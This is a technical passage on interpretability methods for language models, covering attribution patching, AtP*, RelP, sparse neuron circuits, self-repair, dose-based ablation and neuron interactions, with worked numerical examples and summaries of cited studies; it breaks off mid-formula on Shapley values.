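Suppose a network's output is min(a, 1), the smaller of a and 1, and a is 3. Zeroing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat around a = 3, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. The estimate can also be too large. If a is 0.5 and a researcher raises it to 3, the estimated increase is 2.5, but the output rises by only 0.5.

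Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, solve this by averaging the slope over the path between the two values. Between 0 and 3, the slope of min(a, 1) is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance, 3, gives 1, the amount that zeroing removes.

This is exact only if the neuron moves along its path alone, which would take several passes per neuron and so more compute than zeroing it. To save time, researchers can move many neurons together and read off all their slopes at each step, but the scores then may not match the effect of ablating each neuron alone. Suppose two neurons, p and q, are both 1, and the output is min(p + q, 1). Zeroing either one changes nothing. But if both move together from 0 to 1, each has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each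 scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the pair's joint contribution, which is 1.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for large effects that attribution patching misses. They were less concerned about neurons that score too high, because a single real intervention on each one reveals the error. But researchers are unlikely ever to test a neuron near the bottom of the ranking.

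One cause of missed effects is the softmax inside attention heads, which turns scores into attention weights. When a single key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.993 and a score of −5 gives 0.007, so moving from 5 to −5 removes nearly all the attention to that token. But the curve is almost flat at 5, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is only −0.066, about a fifteenth of the real one. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

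The estimate for an MLP neuron uses the activation after the neuron's nonlinearity. Replacing the value just before or just after the nonlinearity has the same effect, but the linear estimate of that effect is more accurate after the nonlinearity because using the later value leaves one fewer nonlinear function to approximate.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which can turn a small error in one into a large error in the total. Suppose patching a neuron raises the margin by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

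To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a network with 12 layers, the example neuron scores 5.0 when they block the layer responsible for the cancellation, 0 when they block its own layer, and 0.05 for each of the other ten. The result is 0.5, which equals the true effect only by luck, but the neuron does move up the ranking. This method is called GradDrop, and combining it with the attention repair gives AtP\*.

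In Pythia 12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had most underestimated on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so other paths must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation fits it only if two indirect paths cancelled each other.

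Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the neurons with the largest true effects. Attribution patching was much faster than alternatives such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of neurons, and AtP\* improved on it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, where the patch changes far more than one property. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so GradDrop is less useful when effects are averaged over many prompts. For MLP neurons in that setting, they recommend ordinary attribution patching. They tested whether the methods ranked neurons correctly, but not whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

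### Learning which neurons to change

A ranking scores each neuron separately, but a researcher may want the smallest group of neurons that can change the answer together. An LSTM with 1,300 units has about 120 billion possible groups of up to four units, far too many to try. De Cao and colleagues replaced this search with gradient descent, which they used to train a mask on Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM.

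Training minimises the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the other form. A penalty on the number of changed units grows while that number exceeds a set limit. Each entry of the mask should end up as 0 or 1, but gradient descent cannot work with values that jump between the two. De Cao and colleagues therefore draw each entry from a distribution that covers the range from 0 to 1 but often gives exactly 0 or 1.

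In their search for units, they also penalise changes to the model's other predictions, measured by KL divergence. When the intervention applied at every word, the penalty lowered the divergence from 0.208 to 0.075, while the share of reversed verb preferences fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%.

REINFORCE, which tries random masks and makes the successful ones more likely, took 3.6 hours to find masks that reversed 87.6% of the preferences when applied only at the subject. These masks averaged 6.0 units. De Cao and colleagues' method took half an hour and reversed 92.3% with an average of 4.3 units. In five retrained LSTMs, their method needed 4.7 units on average, so small groups were not specific to one network.

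### Agreement circuits in Llama

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are a good basis for explaining large language models. Instead, they often use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, most of which are zero on any given input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and these features used the wrong neurons and ranked them with a weak method.

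They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, including "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of a noun, kept the top $k$ as a circuit, and evaluated that circuit on 40 new pairs. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two of the $k$.

Let $m(C)$ be the average margin when everything outside the circuit $C$ is held at its mean, $m(\bar{C})$ the margin when the circuit itself is held at its mean, $m(M)$ the intact model's margin, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin when all the items are at their means. The two scores are

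$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the margin is 3.0 in the intact model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 2.9 with only the circuit intact, and 0.5 with only the circuit ablated. The faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.96, and the completeness is (0.5 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.11.

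### Why the location and the ranking mattered

Earlier studies mostly compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used MLP neurons, whose activations come before the down-projection, the MLP's second matrix. When they ranked components by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores.

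Each MLP neuron contributes to many output coordinates. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and its output weights are spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream. Keeping that signal requires keeping either the one neuron or most of the 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that signals line up with individual neurons because the nonlinearity makes the hidden layer a privileged basis. The scores of MLP neurons also had more extreme values than those of output coordinates, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total.

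Even so, these circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Most of the remaining gap disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched from integrated gradients to a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of their ten. RelP leaves the forward pass alone but calculates the gradients as if the network were simpler:

- The attention weights stay at their values for the current input.
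- Normalisation divides by a fixed number.
- The nonlinearity SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant instead.

Fixing the multiplier replaces the slope of the curve at a point with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the line's slope is 1/3 and the contribution is 1, which matches integrated gradients without any intermediate steps.

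Llama's MLP neurons also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, which requires a further rule. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, so the contributions total 12. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication so that the contributions add up to 6.

Because RelP keeps attention weights fixed, it misses neurons that help only by making an attention head attend to "boys" instead of "car". It should also miss most of the effect of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, because these act mainly through normalisation. AtP\* recomputes attention for patched queries and keys, so the two methods miss different effects.

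### How small are the circuits?

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement, about as good as circuits of the same number of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where MLP neurons were far better than output coordinates and competitive with features. When they ranked Llama's neurons without paired sentences, using zero in place of the counterfactual value, MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits of the neuron types they compared.

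The circuit's 200 or so neurons are a tiny share of the total, since Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons and each is counted separately at every token. But the formulas ablate only the kind of component under study, so the attention heads continue to work when the circuit is made of MLP neurons. The neurons outside the circuit are also held at their means instead of at zero, which preserves any constants they supply. The result shows that about 200 neurons, counted per token, carry nearly all the information about grammatical number that passes through the MLPs on these templates. It doesn't show that Llama could choose verbs with only 200 neurons.

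The connections are less sparse. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Some of the neurons can be interpreted individually. In a circuit of 500 items for "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and has one of the highest scores at both "secretaries" and "near". At "cars", where the model is about to predict the verb, most of the highest-scoring neurons are in late layers and appear to encode whether the verb is singular or plural. This order is expected if the model first registers the subject's number and attention then carries it to the end of the phrase.

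RelP's advantage doesn't extend to the benchmark *MIB*, where the components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The average over five tasks was 0.08 for both RelP and attribution patching applied to connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the same Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

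They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 chosen for that group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggests. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" neurons did not change the top answer.

The groups match those in an earlier study of a different model, which used cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with sparse features. The match is encouraging, though *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that transcoders can misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. The researchers also chose fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons, and chose them for their readable descriptions, so the remaining 234 might not fit the groups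 as neatly.

A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing, because it covered all 50 questions and used only multipliers between 0 and 2. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. This is consistent with the neuron helping the model take the last step, although it doesn't show that the neuron does nothing else.

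### Small circuits that only look faithful

Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the model so much that the circuit may reach the right answer in a way the intact model never does. The clearest evidence comes from an attempt to replicate *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for particular tasks.

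*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, applied this pruning method to two-layer models trained on simple stories. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, as Gao and colleagues had found. The post then tested the method on a meaningless task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. This suggests that the method favours real behaviour to some extent, but it can also produce behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

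In another test, the model had to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so the pronoun could be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The intact model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name and failed on almost all the sentences with two names of the same gender. Some components also responded to different things in the pruned and intact models.

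Normalisation makes this shortcut easier. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up whatever is left, turning a weak push towards the right word into a strong one. Fixing the normalisation at its original values led to much larger circuits, but in one of the two models compared, they generalised even worse.

A comment on the post suggests cancellation as another explanation. For example, suppose three neurons contribute 3, 4 and −4 to a margin of 3. A circuit containing only the first has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, even though it leaves out the two neurons with the largest effects. Those two might not cancel on other sentences.

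The commenter suspects that the same thing affects recent work on neurons but has not checked. According to the post, circuits selected by attribution should be more faithful because they are not optimised directly for the final result, but this needs testing. The example partly supports this. A mask trained to use few neurons would keep only the first one, whereas a ranking by the absolute size of the effects would pick the other two first. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons instead of training a mask, so the objection applies less to their circuits, but their test sentences came from the same templates as those used for ranking.

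The commenter proposes letting an optimiser choose which neurons outside the circuit to ablate, to do as much damage as possible. In the example, ablating only the neuron that contributes 4 lowers the margin to −1, which shows that the circuit is missing something. The optimiser needs limits, or it might exploit random noise and make even a good circuit fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) search over inputs instead and test three published circuits on those where the circuit's output differs most from the full model's.

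*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that faithfulness also depends on the details of the ablation. A post with the same title reports that switching from resampled values to means greatly raised the score of one published circuit, and that scores varied a lot between inputs. An average can hide this variation, since a circuit with margins of 6 and 0 on two sentences gets the same faithfulness as one with margins of 3 on both.

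### Testing the candidates

Kramár and colleagues recommend using estimates only to decide which neurons to test. They then actually patch each neuron, starting at the top of the ranking, which removes the false positives. Testing the top 1,000 neurons this way takes 1,000 forward passes per pair of prompts instead of billions.

To check for omissions, they patch random subsets of the remaining neurons. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any neuron the ranking missed. The limit is valid only if the effects of different neurons are roughly additive.

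A high score is only a reason to test a neuron with real interventions, which should include sentences of a different kind from those used for the selection. New sentences with one male and one female name would not have exposed the faulty pruned circuits.

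## Why does removing a neuron often change less than expected?

An influential neuron can look minor even when researchers actually intervene on it, because other paths through the network may cancel most of its direct effect. This apparently happened with two of the Pythia neurons that Kramár and colleagues studied.

Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the margin for "greet" over "greets", and a later neuron reads the first one's output and subtracts 2. The margin is 2. If a researcher removes the first neuron, its 4 disappears, but the later neuron then has nothing to respond to, so its −2 disappears too. The margin falls from 2 to 0. The total effect is therefore only 2, although the direct effect is 4. Researchers call the difference self-repair:

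$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

The name suggests a response to damage, but in this example nothing was switched on. An opposition that had been there all along disappeared.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding, with the normalisation held fixed. For the total effect, they replaced the output with values from 15 other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend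 on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the top answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered it less.

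The downstream response was roughly proportional to the direct effect removed. For ablations of the attention in layer 23, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 4 would typically have a total effect of about 1.2.

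Researchers who had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused it, but this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

### Ablating single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) therefore ablates single attention heads on ordinary text, using models from several families and up to a million tokens. It replaces each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text and measures the logit of the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

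Each head matters on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, the rest of the model sometimes made up for almost nothing and sometimes for more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without it. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the direct effect didn't predict the change in the logit at all. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

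### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair involves no later neurons or heads. In Pythia 1B, the attention and the MLP of each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer. Several last-layer heads still showed self-repair.

The cause is the same rescaling that entropy neurons exploit. If an ablation makes the residual stream shorter, the normalisation divides it by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream grows. Let $\ell$ be the logit before the ablation, $d$ the head's direct effect, and $g$ the old divisor over the new one. If the replacement value contributes nothing directly, the new logit is

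$$\ell' = g\,(\ell - d)$$

and the self-repair is $(g - 1)(\ell - d)$.

For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 1, and $g$ is 1.05. The new logit is 1.05 × 9 = 9.45, so the total effect is 0.55 and the self-repair is 0.45. The 5% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution because it also amplifies the other 9 units. The distortion is usually smaller for a margin, which is another reason to measure a margin instead of a single logit. If the margin is 3 and the head contributes 2 of it, the same change in scale gives a new margin of 1.05 instead of 1, so the self-repair is only 0.05.

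Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating one attention head in Pythia 160M changed the LayerNorm divisor on the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to raise it.

The paper estimates the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but is inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. In one place it is the head's direct effect, and in others it is the self-repair. The paper treats the figure as a rough indication. To reduce the problem, it recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed, but holding it fixed would also hide most of what entropy neurons do.

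### Neurons that oppose an earlier component

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia 160M and compared the direct effect of each of the layer's 3,072 neurons before and after. On many of the tokens where the layer repaired the most, the neuron responsible for the most repair had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as in the example with 4 and −2.

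A few neurons can account for much of the repair. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama 7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect. However, Rushing and Nanda picked that neuron separately for each token, after seeing how much every neuron had changed, and picking the largest of 11,008 changes tends to make one neuron's contribution look large. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

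The neurons that did the repairing also differed between texts. For the head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens, so no fixed group of neurons seems to be responsible.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation for this behavior, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer reduces the remaining error in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer, so if one head fails to make a correction, a later head that can make it will do so. They found a head in GPT-2 medium that fits the idea. When they added three times the head's own output to its input, its direct effect shrank, as it should if that output indicates that the correction has already been made. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate for the removal of heads that continue repeated text, and Rushing and Nanda describe the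 hypothesis as speculative.

### Opposition or backup?

Two different circuits can produce the same amount of self-repair. The table compares the opposing neuron from the earlier example with a hypothetical backup neuron, which contributes nothing until the first neuron is removed.

| Circuit | State | First neuron | Later neuron | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | intact | 4 | −2 | 2 |
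| Opposition | first neuron removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup | first neuron removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both circuits, the first neuron has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 2, but removing it eliminates the whole margin in the first circuit and only half of it in the second. McGrath and colleagues use a similar pair of toy circuits to show that a small total effect can come from either erasure or repair. The later neuron's contribution in the intact network distinguishes the two cases, since it is −2 with erasure and 0 with repair.

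In Chinchilla, the late MLPs resemble the first circuit because they were already lowering the top answer's logit before the ablation. The attention in layer 20 is closer to the second circuit because its contribution grew after the ablation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single explanation is enough. In their account, each later unit responds to the ablated neuron with a fixed strength that exists before any intervention, and what looks like repair is the same response at a different input.

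An ordinary ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states. At half the first neuron's normal contribution, an opposing neuron that responds in proportion would subtract 1, whereas a backup that switches on only when the first neuron is almost gone would still add nothing. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the activation in steps. They take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in the property under study, and define the midpoint and the contrast of the neuron's activations:

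$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 sets the neuron to its normal value on $x$, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on $x'$. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, so it no longer distinguishes the prompts.

Any replacement value can be placed on this scale. For the invented number neuron, with an activation of 2.6 after plural subjects and 2.4 after singular ones, the doses are:

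| Replacement | Dose after "the boys" | Dose after "the boy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean (2.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual patch | −1 | −1 |
| Resample from the same task | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Zero | −25 | 25 |

Zero is far outside this neuron's natural range and acts like a very strong singular signal in both sentences, which is why the two doses have opposite signs.

The dose also varies between pairs of prompts. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, mean ablation gave an average dose of about 0, as expected on balanced data, but on some pairs the dose reached 5.1 in either direction because dividing by a small contrast gives a large number. The same ablation therefore changes the signal by different amounts in different sentences.

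### Verdict neurons and their counterweights

The main experiments used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and Ahmad and colleagues kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. The margin was the average logit over spellings of the right answer, minus the same average for the wrong answer.

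In each model, one or two MLP neurons supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. These neurons had first stood out because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply, so here a search for encoded information did lead to neurons that the models use. Replacing these neurons' activations with their values from the other statement lowered the margin by 52.7% in Llama, which had one such neuron, and by up to 56.6% in Mistral, which had two.

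Ahmad and colleagues overstate these neurons' share of the verdict when they conclude that it is more than half. Swapping a signal reverses it instead of just removing it, so a neuron that carried the entire verdict would turn a margin of 8 into −8, a fall of 200%. If that fall counts as 100%, the verdict neurons score a little over a quarter, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

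Next they looked for units that respond to the verdict neurons. Using only the weights, they selected candidates whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie". Of these, 81 came after a verdict neuron and could be affected by it. Fifty-four of the 81 were MLP neurons, and most of the others were coordinates or directions inside attention heads.

For each dose, the researchers set the verdict neurons to that dose in both prompts. They then gave the later unit the value it took on the other prompt under the same conditions, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the unit's contribution, $E$. They propose that it follows a straight line,

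$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma \lambda$$

where $c$ is a constant for each unit and type of statement (true or false), and $\gamma$ is a slope that belongs to the unit. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, and one with a positive slope a relay.

One counterweight in Gemma is an MLP neuron that promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowers the margin by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. With the verdict neurons at a dose of −1, it raises the margin by 0.47 and 0.61. Either a rescue or constant opposition to the verdict signal would produce this increase, because a neuron that always opposes the signal pushes towards the right answer when the signal is wrong. At a dose of 0, where the signal is absent, the fitted line gives contributions of −0.33 and −0.10, so most of the opposition has gone but the neuron still lowers the margin.

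The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. After fitting the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues ran the experiment again at ½ and −½. The lines predicted these results with an $R^2$ of 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma and about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen. The counterweights they checked in the base models, before chat training, responded the same way.

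Researchers can also partly predict from the weights which units respond most. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with a verdict neuron's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Researchers can't tell from the alignment whether a slope is positive or negative, so they still need an intervention to find out.

### Is self-repair really so regular?

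The straight lines are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's finding that self-repair is noisy. Their noise was between individual tokens, while each point on a line is an average over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a later neuron switched on abruptly at a dose of ½ for some pairs, 0 for others and −½ for the rest, its average contribution would still change gradually. The lines therefore show that the average response is regular, but the responses to individual pairs could still be very irregular.

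Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the noise may arise because resampling changes a value by a random amount, which makes the later units' responses vary even if their slopes are fixed. This probably accounts for some of the noise, but they derive the explanation from their law and do not test it on the tokens where Rushing and Nanda saw the variation.

Even the averages do not fall exactly on a straight line. A curve through the three fitted points and straight segments joining neighbouring points both predicted the results at ½ and −½ better than the line did. The curvature was small, and allowing for it hardly changed the slopes. These two doses also lay between the fitted ones, which makes them easier to predict than doses further out. Beyond −1 the response levels off for most units, and only 10 of the 68 stayed on their lines. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim the law only for doses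 between −1 and 1, which excludes many zero ablations.

In the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This evidence is also limited, because swapping a signal need not shorten the residual stream as deleting one does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation remains a cause of self-repair when researchers delete a component.

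The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other neurons, because Ahmad and colleagues looked only at units whose output weights have a readable connection with truth or falsity. They tested one other task, completing sentences with the right name in GPT-2 small. They varied two attention heads that copy the name and measured the ten later heads that other researchers had identified as part of the circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, about seven times the next, belonged to a head already known to suppress the word the model is about to predict. One of the remaining three responded along a curve, which became a straight line when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head. This result is encouraging, but it concerns attention heads, not neurons.

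A negative slope also doesn't prove that a unit opposes anything in the intact model. Suppose the invented backup contributes 2 − 2λ at dose λ, rising from 0 at a dose of 1 to 2 at a dose of 0. Its negative slope makes it a counterweight, but it contributes nothing until the first neuron weakens. Some real counterweights even support the verdict in the intact model. One MLP neuron in Mistral has a constant of 0.25 and a slope of −0.05, so it supports the verdict by about 0.20 at a dose of 1.

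The law covers both backups and opponents if they respond gradually, but not a unit that is insensitive to the verdict neurons in the intact model and responds only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such a unit would contradict their account and that their experiments don't rule one out elsewhere. They have good evidence that much of the compensation on this task is a gradual response that was already present, but this evidence doesn't establish their broader claim that self-repair has a single mechanism.

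### Removing the later neuron as well

Ablation is still useful when self-repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones stand out even when self-repair shrinks their measured effects. Borderline components are harder to judge, because whether a researcher includes them may depend on how much of their effect the network happens to restore.

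One way to find the components responsible for the repair is to ablate them too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much more damage an ablation does after the primary components have been removed. In the backup circuit, removing the later neuron from the intact network has no effect, but removing it once the first neuron is gone lowers the margin from 2 to 0. This increase in damage, from 0 to 2, correctly identifies the later neuron as a backup.

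In the opposition circuit, removing the later neuron from the intact network raises the margin from 2 to 4, a damage of −2. After the first neuron is gone, removing the later one changes nothing, so the damage is 0. The increase in damage is again 2. A ranking based only on this increase would therefore give the opponent and the backup the same score, even though the backup helps the network and the opponent lowers its margin. Researchers should report both damage values, because together they distinguish the opponent from the backup.

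## Do neuron effects add up, and is the responsible group unique?

Two neurons can each seem unimportant when ablated alone, even if nothing else in the network compensates. Suppose neurons p and q are both 1 after "the boys", and the network's support for a plural verb is the larger of the two values. Zeroing either neuron leaves the support at 1, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will dismiss both, although zeroing them together removes all the support. This isn't self-repair, because q's value doesn't change when p is zeroed.

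If the support is instead the smaller of the two values, the opposite error occurs. Each neuron seems to account for the whole effect, so adding the two effects gives twice the total support that could be lost.

### Measuring interactions

Ablating the neurons together exposes both errors. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the fall in the measured quantity when a researcher ablates every neuron in the set $S$. The pairwise interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out:

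$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

| Support for the plural verb | Effect of zeroing p | Effect of zeroing q | Effect of zeroing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of p and q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of p and q | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of p and q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction suggests that the two neurons are redundant, and a negative one means that the two ablations do overlapping damage, as happens when the network needs both.

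Testing pairs is not always enough. If a signal has three copies and any one of them suffices, ablating one or two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but ablating all three removes the signal. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching a group is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members, which makes 4,083 interaction terms for a group of 12. They also found that patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered its margin on the indirect object task by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads of a published circuit did. Patching the other 118 heads must have undone some of the damage.

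### Redundancy in language models

Effects can add up within a group even when it has a backup elsewhere. On the same task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the three main heads that copy the name lowered GPT-2 small's margin by 0.28, close to the sum of their single effects (0.30), so testing only these heads would have shown no sign of redundancy. Ablating them together with eight backup heads lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of all eleven single effects (0.67).

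In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six redundant MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Zeroing any one of them does almost no damage. Zeroing all six at the last token gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

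The six neurons were also nearly sufficient within their layers. Shilov and colleagues kept these six, plus four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt, and zeroed the other MLP neurons in the six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. They left the remaining layers and all the attention heads intact.

Interactions may be less important for other behaviours. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions in 184 pairs of influential neurons in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 43 pairs in a Qwen model with 4 billion. The interactions varied between prompts and did not consistently shift the combined effect away from the sum of the single effects, so the paper uses that sum as a first approximation. It tested only 16 prompts, which is too few to rule out a moderate correction.

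### Dividing the credit

Ablating a single neuron measures its contribution only when all the others are intact. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also accounts for its contribution when some of the others are ablated. One starts with every neuron ablated, restores them one at a time in some order, and credits each neuron with the change that restoring it causes. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

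In the network that uses the larger of p and q, whichever neuron comes back first raises the support from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. In general, if $V(S)$ is the performance with only the neurons in $S$ intact, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons, the value of neuron $i$ is

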